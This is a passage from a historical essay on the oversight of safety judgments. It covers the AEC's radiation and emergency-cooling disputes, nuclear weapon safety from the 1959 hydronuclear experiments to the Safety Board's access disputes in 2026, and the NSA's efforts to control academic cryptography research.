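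By then Tamplin and Gofman had turned to nuclear power. Federal guidelines allowed the population an average dose of 0.17 rad a year from sources such as power plants. (The rad measures the energy that radiation deposits in the body. For the kinds of radiation that matter most here, one rad equals one rem, the unit of biological dose.) They started from cancer rates among people who had received high doses and assumed that each unit of dose does the same harm at low doses as at high ones. They calculated that if every American received the full 0.17 rad every year, there would be 17,000 additional cancers a year.

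If each of about 200 million Americans received 0.17 rem a year, the collective dose would be 34 million person-rem a year. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin's first estimate of 17,000 additional cancers a year therefore amounts to one cancer for every 2,000 person-rem. They later raised the total to 32,000, or one for roughly every 1,060 person-rem. They first asked the government to cut the dose limit to a tenth, and later to allow no radioactive releases at all.

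AEC scientists replied that a dose spread over years probably does less harm than the same dose all at once, and that other experts had made much lower estimates from the same data. They also pointed out that the dose limit was set for people at a plant's fence, and that the whole country could not receive that much. According to the NRC's short history of nuclear regulation, most plants in 1968 released less than 3 percent of the permitted radioactivity in liquids and less than 1 percent in gases. Commissioner Theos Thompson estimated that all the nuclear plants running, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra case of cancer or leukemia a year.

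The commissioners discussed requiring laboratory scientists to clear their popular writing with the AEC. Seaborg and another commissioner, Clarence Larson, argued against it, and the commission chose to let other scientists answer Gofman and Tamplin. But Roger Batzel, an associate director at Livermore, pressed Tamplin to change a paper that called for a moratorium on new reactors. Gofman and Tamplin later said that Batzel had threatened to withhold the money for Tamplin's trip and had cut nearly everything from the paper. Walker thinks they exaggerated the cuts, since the paper Tamplin delivered was still forceful, but he calls the censorship indefensible.

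In July 1970 the *Washington Post* reported that Tamplin had lost eleven of his twelve staff and Gofman two of twelve. Livermore replied that the whole laboratory's budget had shrunk, that seven of Tamplin's people had moved by mutual agreement, and that the work of three others had low priority. Gofman did not consider his own losses a reprisal, because other offices had lost as much or more. Walker could not establish whether the commissioners had voted to act against Tamplin, but he judges the cut in Tamplin's staff retaliatory in intent and effect. AEC staff had earlier written a paper weighing "definitive action" against the two men, and Seaborg had warned that firing them would backfire.

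Gofman also gave other scientists reasons to turn against him. He called the AEC's standards "legalized murder" and told a physicist who disagreed with him that he was an idiot. Livermore's director ordered him to stop writing libelous letters or leave. Tamplin wrongly claimed that federal standards assumed a dose below which radiation was harmless.

Later research supported Gofman and Tamplin's estimate of the risk more than most of their colleagues had. In 1972 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that 0.17 rem a year for the whole population would cause about 6,000 cancer deaths a year, with a range of 3,000 to 15,000, and called the guideline unnecessarily high. Because many cancers are not fatal, the number of cases would be larger, and so closer to Gofman and Tamplin's 17,000. In 2006 another Academy committee estimated that about one person in 100 would develop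 cancer from a dose of 10 rem, or one case per 1,000 person-rem. This is almost exactly the rate behind Gofman and Tamplin's higher figure. It rests on the same kind of extrapolation from higher doses, which some scientists still dispute.

The AEC was right about the doses people actually received. In June 1971 it proposed design goals for new plants that would cut permissible releases about a hundredfold, far more than Gofman and Tamplin had first asked for. One goal limited the total dose to the surrounding population to 400 person-rem a year for each 1,000 megawatts of capacity. Even at one cancer per 1,000 person-rem, a 1,000-megawatt plant that met this limit would cause about 0.4 cases a year.

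The AEC's regulatory staff had wanted numerical goals before the dispute became public, but early in 1970 the Joint Committee forced the commission to drop them. In 1971 the commissioners went ahead with the goals over Holifield's objections. Walker thinks they probably would not have defied the committee without the public pressure that Gofman and Tamplin helped create.

### Whether emergency cooling would work

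The fuel in a power reactor sits in thin zirconium tubes, called cladding, and water under high pressure carries off the heat. If a large pipe breaks, the water turns to steam and rushes out, leaving nothing to cool the fuel. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive fission products keep giving off heat, at first about 7 percent of full power, or about 200 megawatts in a plant that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat.

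As the fuel gets hotter, the zirconium tubes that hold it react with steam. The reaction adds heat, releases hydrogen that can explode, and makes the metal brittle. The tubes may also swell and narrow the channels between them. If the tubes shatter, the fuel can collapse into a mass that water cannot cool, and then melt. An emergency cooling system is supposed to spray or flood the core before this happens.

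Until the mid-1960s the AEC relied on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. In 1967 a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge, half of whose members came from industry, reported that the containment building of a large reactor might fail in a meltdown. Public safety therefore depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested under realistic conditions. The AEC published the task force's report but left its findings out of the press release, and it withdrew the report number, which made copies harder to get.

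The AEC's tests of emergency cooling at its reactor station in Idaho were going slowly. The regulatory staff wanted the results for its licensing decisions, but Milton Shaw controlled the money for safety research. His division also developed reactors, and he, the commissioners and the Joint Committee gave priority to the fast breeder, a reactor that would make more fuel than it used. Annual spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The White House budget office asked why the AEC needed more safety research if it was already licensing the plants as safe.

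In November and December 1970 the Idaho contractor ran four small tests. The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and electric heaters replaced the nuclear fuel. The researchers let the cooling water escape and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept about 90 percent of the emergency water from reaching the core, and it flowed out through the break instead. The tests did not prove that a real system would fail, because the model had only one cooling loop, while commercial plants had two to four, which gave the water more routes to the core. But the engineers' calculations had not predicted the result, and the AEC was relying on similar calculations to license real plants.

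Oak Ridge's tests on fuel rods were also troubling. Manufacturers said the cladding would survive up to 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit, but Oak Ridge found that it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees or 35 minutes at 1,950. The cladding could also swell by more than 100 percent, while industry tests had found no more than 60 percent.

Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, asked a task force under Stephen Hanauer to investigate. Hanauer learned that eight of the twelve people working on the supporting tests in Idaho were about to lose their jobs for lack of money. Staff had also taken the test model apart to build a better one, and had no money to reassemble it.

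The AEC tried to keep the results within the agency and did not tell even the Joint Committee until two committee members heard about them in Idaho. The *Washington Post* broke the story on May 26, 1971. On June 19, before Hanauer's group had finished, the AEC issued interim rules that capped cladding temperature at 2,300 degrees. It hurried because congressional hearings on licensing were three days away, utilities were short of power, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder reactor.

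William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff doubted the new limit would keep the cladding from becoming brittle under all conditions. He did not oppose the industry, and in 1964 had complained that Brookhaven's accident study was too pessimistic and would harm nuclear power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, publicly made similar criticisms and called for a halt to new operating licenses. In December the board considering a license for the Indian Point II reactor in New York said it lacked the information to grant one.

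The AEC opened a general hearing in January 1972 to avoid repeating the same argument in every licensing case. The NRC describes it as one of the longest rulemaking hearings in American history, with 135 days of sessions and more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Opponents of nuclear power could now question the AEC's own experts. Philip Rittenhouse, who worked on fuel-rod failure at Oak Ridge, testified that he had doubts about the interim rules and named colleagues who shared those doubts. The AEC announced the final rule in December 1973.

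| | Limit or finding for the zirconium cladding |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers' position | Safe up to 2,700°F |
| Oak Ridge tests | Brittle after 2 minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F |
| Interim rules, June 1971 | No more than 2,300°F, with no more than 1 percent of the cladding reacting with steam or water |
| Final rule, December 1973 | No more than 2,200°F, with oxidation of no more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point |

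The 17 percent limit may have mattered more than the lower temperature. Oak Ridge had shown that the damage depends on how hot the metal gets and how long it stays hot, and the depth of oxidation reflects both. The interim limit of 1 percent applied to the cladding as a whole, so a few tubes could still have become dangerously brittle. Walker writes that the cooling problems eventually proved solvable, so the AEC was right that the designs were not fundamentally flawed, although the evidence in 1971 was too thin, as the laboratory scientists had said.

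Alvin Weinberg, who had directed Oak Ridge since 1955, lost his post in 1973. He had taken his staff's doubts about reactor safety seriously, and he recalled in his memoirs that Holifield told him it might be time to leave nuclear energy if he was so concerned about safety. Weinberg also favored Oak Ridge's own molten-salt reactor design over Shaw's breeder, and it is hard to tell how much each dispute contributed to his removal. Because he worked for Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge under contract, the government could get rid of him without the written charges and hearing that Oppenheimer had received.

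### The breakup of the AEC

Critics had long said that the AEC had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg in 1971, told the industry that the AEC would now act as "a referee serving the public interest" and would no longer fight its battles. But he could not move the regulators out of the AEC. The energy crisis of 1973 and 1974 finally prompted the split, when Nixon asked Congress for a new agency, partly in the hope of licensing reactors faster. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation the following January. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the AEC's other work and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

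Historians differ on how badly the AEC regulated. Hamblin (2023), in *Thomas R. Wellock. Safe Enough?*, writes that the AEC did little to impose safety standards in its early years and often deferred to manufacturers. The NRC's history is more favorable to the regulatory staff, describing requirements they imposed over the industry's protests. The two views mostly describe different levels of the agency. In the disputes over radiation and emergency cooling, the staff often asked for more caution, but the commissioners, Shaw's division and the Joint Committee could refuse.

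The 1974 law removed much of that obstacle. The NRC's commissioners did not have to promote reactors, so they were less likely to overrule their staff for the sake of development. The law also gave the NRC its own research office, so regulators no longer had to ask a division like Shaw's for tests. Congress moved the regulator out of the agency that promoted reactors, whereas the government's testers of AI models now work in the Commerce Department.

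Separation did not make the new agency's judgment reliable. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and reduced it sharply, and about half the core melted. The cooling hearings had concentrated on a different kind of accident, the sudden break of a large pipe.

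The 1974 law did not protect laboratory employees who raised safety concerns, and Congress added no such protection for nuclear workers until 1978. The limit on liability also stayed in place. The law also left the regulator open to pressure from the president. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, and in June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, the first sitting NRC commissioner ever dismissed by a president, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. According to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), the rewrite is meant to make licensing faster, more efficient and more consistent so that the country can build more reactors. Supporters see this as overdue reform, but it also means that a president who wants more reactors can press the regulator directly, without going through a promotional agency.

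The split also excluded nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Livermore went to the Energy Research and Development Administration and then to the Energy Department, so the agency that ordered the weapons and paid for the laboratories continued to oversee their safety.

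## Safety judgments on the US nuclear stockpile, 1958 to today

American nuclear weapon designers had to make sure a crash or fire could not set off a weapon. An implosion bomb, like the one tested at Trinity, works only if its high explosive squeezes the nuclear core evenly from all sides. In an accident, the explosive is more likely to go off at a single point. A weapon is called one-point safe if such a detonation releases practically no nuclear energy.

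In most early weapons, some or all of the nuclear material stayed apart from the explosive until shortly before use. That became difficult after 1955, when designers began adding a little deuterium and tritium to the core to boost the explosion. Boosted weapons were small and light enough for missiles, but most were fully assembled at all times, so their safety depended on the design of the core and explosive. Computers could not yet predict what a one-point detonation would do. More than a third of Los Alamos's 29 tests of boosted designs from 1955 to 1957 were safety tests.

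### The hydronuclear experiments

The United States suspended nuclear tests on October 31, 1958. Los Alamos designers used the pause to study some puzzling results from the last safety tests. In June 1959 Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer reported that a weapon's safety seemed to depend on where the detonation started, so a design that had passed one test might fail if the explosive detonated from a different point. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt 1987), a Los Alamos report, recounts that their memo cast doubt on four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958. The military halted some production and severely restricted how its crews handled the weapons.

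Mechanical safety devices were impractical for some of these weapons, and a redesign seemed to require the nuclear tests that the moratorium ruled out. In August 1959 Los Alamos proposed detonating the explosive around a core with too little nuclear material for a chain reaction, then repeating the test with slightly more material each time until its scientists detected the beginning of one. They could then work out how the complete weapon would behave. Fermi had built his first reactor in much the same way, adding material gradually in layers.

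Bradbury, still the laboratory's director, attached a condition. He wrote that his staff "must be confident that what they are being asked to do is honest" and in line with national policy, and that the president had to understand the full implications. Eisenhower agreed to the plan in September and approved the series in December, after the AEC's chairman told him that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. Los Alamos was then told that this kind of experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium. The government made no announcement, so neither the public nor the Soviet Union could dispute that interpretation.

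The first experiment took place underground at Los Alamos on January 12, 1960. By April 1 the laboratory had answered the most urgent questions, and no experiment had released more than about a thousandth of a pound's worth of nuclear energy. Los Alamos ran 35 experiments before the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and Livermore ran fewer in Nevada. The largest release at Los Alamos was four-tenths of a pound.

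Before the moratorium, a safer version of the first weapon Los Alamos studied had already passed a full nuclear test, so the laboratory could modify the bombs in the stockpile. It had no tested safer version of another weapon that was about to enter production. The experiments showed how to make that weapon safe, but nobody knew how powerful the safe version would be, and the military did not get it until well after testing resumed.

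In 1966 a B-52 bomber crashed near Palomares, Spain, and the high explosive in at least one of its bombs detonated. Plutonium spread over the area, but there was no nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times as likely without the modification.

### One in a million and one in a billion

In 1968 the Defense Department expressed these concerns as numerical limits. Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, sent the limits to the AEC, and American weapons still had to meet them when the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprinted them. The weapons' customer therefore set the standard that the laboratories had to meet.

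| Situation | What must not happen | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| The high explosive detonates at one point | A nuclear release greater than 4 pounds of TNT | 1 in a million for each such detonation |
| Normal storage and handling, before any arming signal | A nuclear detonation because parts malfunction | 1 in a billion over a warhead's lifetime |
| An accident such as a fire or crash, before any arming signal | A nuclear detonation because parts malfunction | 1 in a million for each accident |

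The one-in-a-million limits apply after something has gone wrong, while the one-in-a-billion limit covers a warhead's whole life. The United States had roughly 30,000 warheads in the late 1960s. If each had exactly met the lifetime limit, the chance that any of them would explode in normal storage and handling would have been about 30,000 in a billion, or 1 in 33,000.

No laboratory can show by testing alone that a weapon meets such a limit. To be 95 percent confident that a failure rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million trials without a failure, so they rely on calculation instead. In 1972 Sandia, the laboratory in New Mexico that designs the weapons' electrical systems, developed a safety system with two "strong links". These switches isolate the firing circuits until each receives its own signal, one from the operator and one from the motion of the weapon's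 flight. If each switch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in an accident, the chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

That multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and a hot enough fire might destroy both switches. Sandia therefore added a "weak link", a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links. Even so, the House committee's panel thought it physically impossible to confirm the limits for every kind of accident. William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official, wrote in a history published by the National Security Archive (2022) that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

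### Peurifoy and the older bombs

Weapons already in the stockpile did not have the new system. Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973 and reviewed the safety of these older weapons. He claimed only that nobody could still presume they were safe in a fire or a crash, not that they were unsafe. He wanted the military to refit or retire them.

The first resistance came from his own laboratory. When he briefed Sandia's senior managers in February 1974, most of the vice presidents were unconvinced, indifferent or hostile. Opponents argued that a refit would damage Sandia's reputation by suggesting that the laboratory had been wrong about safety for years. They preferred to wait for new weapons to replace the old ones and did not want to spend research money on bombs already in the stockpile.

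Glenn Fowler, one of the vice presidents, took Peurifoy's side. Later that year he sent a letter with the subject line "Safety of Aircraft Delivered Nuclear Weapons Now in Stockpile" to Major General Ernest Graves, who handled military applications at the AEC. Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* reproduces the letter. Engineers also took charred circuit boards to people across the government to show how a fire could create new electrical paths. They briefed more than 5,000 people between 1975 and 1990, according to the case study *Reducing catastrophic risk from inside the US*.

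New bombs with the safety system entered the stockpile in 1976 or 1977, depending on the account, but the government did not begin modifying old ones until 1984. A presidential task group under William Clark called this delay "distressing" in 1985. By the start of 1990 only 52 percent of the stockpile had the system.

The SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while on alert at their bases, caused the most concern. A fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a parked bomber, might have scattered plutonium or caused a nuclear explosion. Engineers had warned of the danger repeatedly since 1974. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert in June 1990, after the concern became public.

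The military had reasons for moving slowly. No American weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, and none had scattered plutonium since 1968, when the Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air. Officials also believed that existing designs and handling rules were safe enough, and they gave new weapons priority in a limited budget. But such accidents were too rare for a good record to prove much, and sixteen years was a long delay in dealing with a known hazard on runways.

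### What the Drell panel found

The House Armed Services Committee asked three scientists, chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell, to review the stockpile's safety. Their December 1990 report found that serious problems "known for at least a decade" had received no attention. New three-dimensional computer models had also shown that, for some warheads, the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation was greater than experts had believed. The older two-dimensional models had been inadequate and sometimes misleading.

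The panel faulted the way the government made these decisions as well as the weapons themselves. The military service that used a weapon always chaired the two groups that reviewed its safety, and most members were usually officers or civilians who reported to that service. An officer who objected could therefore harm his career. In the Energy Department, the post responsible for weapons had been vacant or filled by an acting official for more than three years.

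The panel proposed "red teams" of experts from outside a weapon's design group to look for dangers the designers had missed. It said that in a dispute, officials should have to prove a weapon was safe, rather than rely on a lack of evidence that it was unsafe. The panel also wanted the directors of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, to have a formal right to take exceptional safety concerns directly to the secretaries of defense and energy.

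The panel's hardest case was the W88 warhead on the Navy's new Trident II missile. Designers could have used an insensitive explosive, which detonates on impact only at about 1,200 miles an hour, compared with about 100 for the conventional kind. But the insensitive explosive has only two-thirds as much energy per pound, so using it would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, cutting the missile's range by perhaps 10 percent, or making each warhead somewhat less powerful. In 1983 officials had chosen the conventional explosive, partly because they thought submarine bases were isolated enough to make the safety advantage negligible. The panel asked for a review of that choice, with a redesign as one option. The Navy kept the conventional explosive in the warhead.

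If the explosive in a typical warhead detonated, plutonium could contaminate about 100 square kilometers downwind. The panel estimated that cleanup would cost at least half a billion dollars. Taxpayers would have paid most of it, because the government owned the weapons and indemnified its contractors.

### The directors' letters

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 and has since relied on its laboratories' judgment that the weapons still work and are safe. Congress wrote the yearly assessment procedure into law in 2002. The U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* requires each laboratory director to assess the safety, reliability and performance of every weapon type for which he or she is directly responsible. The commander of US Strategic Command, who would direct the weapons in a war, makes a separate assessment.

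| Deadline | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| December 1 | Each director and the commander | Report to the secretary of energy or defense and to the Nuclear Weapons Council |
| February 1 | The two secretaries | Send every report to the president "without change", with any comments of their own |
| March 15 | The president | Forward everything to Congress |
| March 30 | The directors and the commander | Brief the congressional defense committees if the president has not forwarded the reports |

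The law requires a director to report the results of the assessment, but not to certify that a weapon is safe. The director must also say whether an underground nuclear test is necessary to resolve any problem and, if so, identify the test. The report must disclose anything that makes it harder for the director to reach an accurate judgment.

In 1945 Groves could hold Szilard's petition for a week because no rule required him to forward it. Today the secretaries can disagree with a director in their comments, but they cannot change or withhold the report. The president also cannot prevent the directors from reaching Congress by failing to act.

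Since 1997, a second law has barred the president's representatives from acting against a director for giving views on the stockpile's safety to the president, the National Security Council or Congress. In 2013 Congress extended the ban to everyone, and the current text is in the U.S. Code's *Advice to President and Congress Regarding Safety, Security, and Reliability*. But the new version forbids action against a director "from presenting" professional views, while the old one used "for presenting", according to notes in the U.S. Code. A lawyer could argue that the new wording covers only attempts to silence a director in advance, not punishment afterward.

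The directors can report that a weapon is unsafe, but neither law requires it to be taken out of service when they do. The president and the military make that decision, and the weapon stays where it is until they act. The directors still have considerable real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because few officials know enough to contradict them and because Congress would have a copy of any written warning a president ignored. The public would not see the warning, since the reports are classified. The protection also covers only directors, plant managers of the same rank and members of the Nuclear Weapons Council, so an engineer in Peurifoy's position would still have to persuade his own superiors first.

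### Whether the directors can judge independently

The Energy Department pays for all three laboratories, so critics can fairly ask whether a director who needs its money will tell it bad news. Congress tried to address this by requiring each director to use a red team that includes experts from the other two laboratories. Those experts know the subject and have a professional interest in finding a rival's mistakes, but the same department pays them. They also report to the director whose work they are reviewing, and that director gives the secretary a "concise summary" of their findings. Although the secretary may not edit what the director writes, the director can decide how much of the red team's criticism to pass on.

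Financial pressure can also encourage a laboratory to report a flaw, because fixing it can bring years of work. In 1987 Thorn and Westervelt concluded from the hydronuclear experiments that a country that depends on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble if it stops testing them. The same year, *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, by three Livermore scientists (Miller, Brown and Alonso 1987), opened with a chapter on the need for nuclear testing. The scientists may have been right, but testing was also a large part of their laboratories' work. Congress sought another opinion from Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who was more skeptical about testing, and in 1991 he wrote a further report on weapon safety, *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*.

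Since testing ended, the directors have regularly advised that no technical problem requires a new test, which is evidence against the idea that they simply ask for whatever their laboratories used to do. But they now lose little by giving this advice, because the laboratories receive large budgets for computer simulation and for extending the lives of old warheads. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Tribute to Robert L. Peurifoy* records that, after he retired, Peurifoy criticized the more ambitious life-extension programs for wasting money and moving weapons away from designs that had passed nuclear tests.

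The objection grew stronger in the 2000s. Companies whose owners included the University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel took over Los Alamos in 2006 and Livermore in 2007. The Energy Department paid each company an annual fee that depended partly on the department's rating of its performance, and each laboratory's director was also the company's president. So a director who wrote an unwelcome letter was writing to the customer that set the company's fee. In 2018 a group of nonprofit institutions replaced the company at Los Alamos.

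Outsiders cannot tell whether the fees changed what directors wrote, because the letters are secret. But a laboratory may play down a danger even when there is no profit in doing so. In 1974 AT&T ran Sandia under contract without a fee, and the laboratory's managers still resisted Peurifoy to protect their reputation and research budget. Bradbury's staff also depended on government money, but in 1959 they reported a flaw that stopped production. They had found it themselves before anyone could blame them for an accident, and fixing it gave the laboratory important work. A director's letter is probably most reliable about such problems and least reliable about the laboratory's own past mistakes.

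### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) as an outside check on the plants and laboratories that make and maintain weapons, but not on the weapons in military hands. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent. The board gives the energy secretary analysis, advice and recommendations. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a department presentation, describes the secretary as both "operator and regulator" of these facilities. The secretary must answer a formal recommendation but can reject it. The NRC, by contrast, can order a civilian reactor to shut down.

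The board cannot give the department orders, so its influence depends on what it can find out. By law it is entitled to "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, staff and information it considers necessary, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. In May 2018 the department issued an order that sharply limited the board's access to contractors, Defense Daily reported. Congress responded by narrowing the secretary's power to refuse access, and in February 2022 the two agencies signed an access agreement that seemed to end the dispute, according to Weapons Complex Monitor. In July 2025 the board's acting chairman, Summers (2025), told Congress that the department had denied the board nothing in the previous six months.

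The board had been down to two members since January 2025, and when Thomas Summers's term ended that October, only Patricia Lee remained. The GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains that a law passed for fiscal year 2020 prevents most members from staying on after their terms end. The Spokesman-Review reported that the board would lose the power to make formal recommendations after a year with fewer than three members. That year ended in January 2026 with the seats still empty. The White House could thus take away the board's main power by leaving seats empty, without asking Congress to change the law.

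Just before Summers left, the board published a review of the building at Los Alamos where workers make plutonium cores for warheads. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that the board found the department was putting new production capacity ahead of safety improvements. Some of the building's safety case rested on assumptions that "cannot be technically verified". The board wanted a ventilation system that would reliably filter the air after an accident, while the department preferred to rely on the building itself, which might let some unfiltered air escape. Congress requires the department to be able to make 30 cores a year by 2030.

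The dispute over access returned in 2026. On March 10 senior department officials sent field offices a memorandum with "clarifying instructions" on dealing with the board. The DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026) says that the field office in Nevada, where the department does experiments with nuclear materials, then began refusing the board's requests and cited the memorandum. In April Lee (2026) asked the secretary to either grant the outstanding requests or deny them formally, as the law provides.

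On July 10 she told Congress that the department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months, and that some of the refusals withdrew access the board had long had. In her letter, she called the problems the most significant in the board's history, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). The board could not review the electrical testers at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, even though workers rely on them to keep stray current away from nuclear explosives. The department also withheld many draft safety rules it was revising. An agency has some reason to withhold unfinished drafts, but the board had also lost access to schedules of highly hazardous work and to operational databases, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

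Critics connect the refusals to a department effort called Project Velocity. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), the project appears intended to weaken safety rules and oversight so that the country can make weapons faster. The association campaigns for arms control, and its account of the motive is an inference. In July the board suspended publication of many of its routine safety reports, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026), so people living near the sites lost a regular source of safety information. In November the White House had still not nominated enough members to fill the board.

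## The National Security Agency and academic cryptography, 1975–1985, and the AI findings of 2026

The Energy Department owns the weapons laboratories and pays the people who work there. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had no comparable control over the university researchers who took up cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, in the 1970s. Killian (1982) notes in *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts* that practically all universities had banned secret work on campus after the war. Publishing cryptography research can itself do harm, because a paper may show a foreign government how to make a code that the NSA cannot read or break one that Americans use. Authority over safety therefore meant deciding what researchers could publish.

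### Patent secrecy orders

The government's strongest power over private research was the secrecy order, which forbids inventors to disclose the contents of their patent applications and delays the patent. Congress first allowed such orders near the end of the First World War and revived them in July 1940. Unlike the OSRD's patent clauses, which applied only to its contractors, secrecy orders also applied to companies that had never taken government money. From 1941, anyone who violated a secrecy order faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

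The economist Daniel Gross puts the wartime total at about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 patents filed (Gross 2022, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*). Staff from four agencies, including the OSRD, reviewed applications that patent examiners had marked as relevant to defense. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose an order, but all four had to agree to lift one. Inventors could not appeal, though they could offer the invention to the government and later seek payment for its use. In November 1945 the government lifted nearly all the orders at once. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy.

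Because the secrecy orders ended together, inventions from 1940 had usually been secret for years and those from 1945 only for months. Gross used this difference to measure the effect of secrecy. After adjusting for the trend in similar patents that were never secret, he found that among companies without OSRD contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited by a later patent than those filed in 1940. The gap came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and then it faded. This suggests that secrecy reduced follow-on inventions for a few years, but not permanently.

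Companies with a large share of their applications under secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in those fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without an OSRD contract. Patent records cannot show whether these companies stopped inventing or only stopped filing. But the orders do seem to have kept the inventions secret, since new technical terms from the secret patents spread to other patents and books only after the government lifted the orders.

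The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the power permanent. It limited each order to one year, though the agency concerned can renew it, and gave inventors a way to appeal. Agencies renew most orders every year, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017), a policy research group that counted 5,784 orders in force at the end of the 2017 fiscal year. Of the 132 new orders that year, 39 were imposed on private inventors in whose work the government had no property interest. The federation calls such orders constitutionally suspect because they restrain a private person's speech in advance. The commissioner for patents must issue an order whenever the head of an interested agency considers disclosure detrimental to national security (Federal Register, 2025).

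However, the Act applies only to people who seek a patent, so it doesn't cover a mathematician who just publishes a theorem. Atomic scientists could not avoid secrecy this way, because their work was secret from the moment they did it.

### A letter, two secrecy orders and two grants

In 1975 a researcher with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked whether the NSA alone had the legal right to fund cryptography. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the foundation's lawyers found no basis for the idea. Cryptographers could therefore get federal money from a civilian agency. In May 1977 two NSA officials visited the foundation to ask for closer coordination. A program officer agreed to send them cryptography proposals for review, but said the foundation would not accept an unexplained recommendation against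 funding.

That year the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, was preparing a symposium with several papers on powerful new encryption methods, some from Martin Hellman's group at Stanford. Joseph Meyer, a member, wrote to warn the IEEE that it and the speakers might face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act, which treated cryptography with defense uses as a munition. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. The IEEE held the symposium anyway, and faculty advisers presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal support. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, who directed the NSA, denied that it had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

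The government then issued official secrecy orders. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that he could go to prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The letter gave no reason or end date and did not mention his right to appeal under the 1951 Act. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order on a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both cases caused a public furor. The government withdrew the order on Davida's device in June 1978 and the one on the scrambler in October.

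The NSA then tried to fund the research itself. In the summer of 1980, Inman wrote to the foundation about grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA, an encryption method that now protects much of the internet. He said that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and proposed that the two men approach the NSA for support. As their sponsor, the NSA could have set the terms of publication.

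The foundation funded both men itself, but Adleman's grant, approved in December 1980, carried a new condition that he report any result that might need classification and hold it back for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT, where Rivest worked, refused the same wording, saying that it conflicted with university policy and was unnecessary because MIT already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The foundation negotiated a milder clause, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981. The NSA also began a program of unclassified research grants and made its first award in the 1982 fiscal year.

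### The voluntary review of 1981

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with money from the foundation. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered requiring all authors to submit cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. They rejected the idea partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary, since they had neither sought nor received security clearances.

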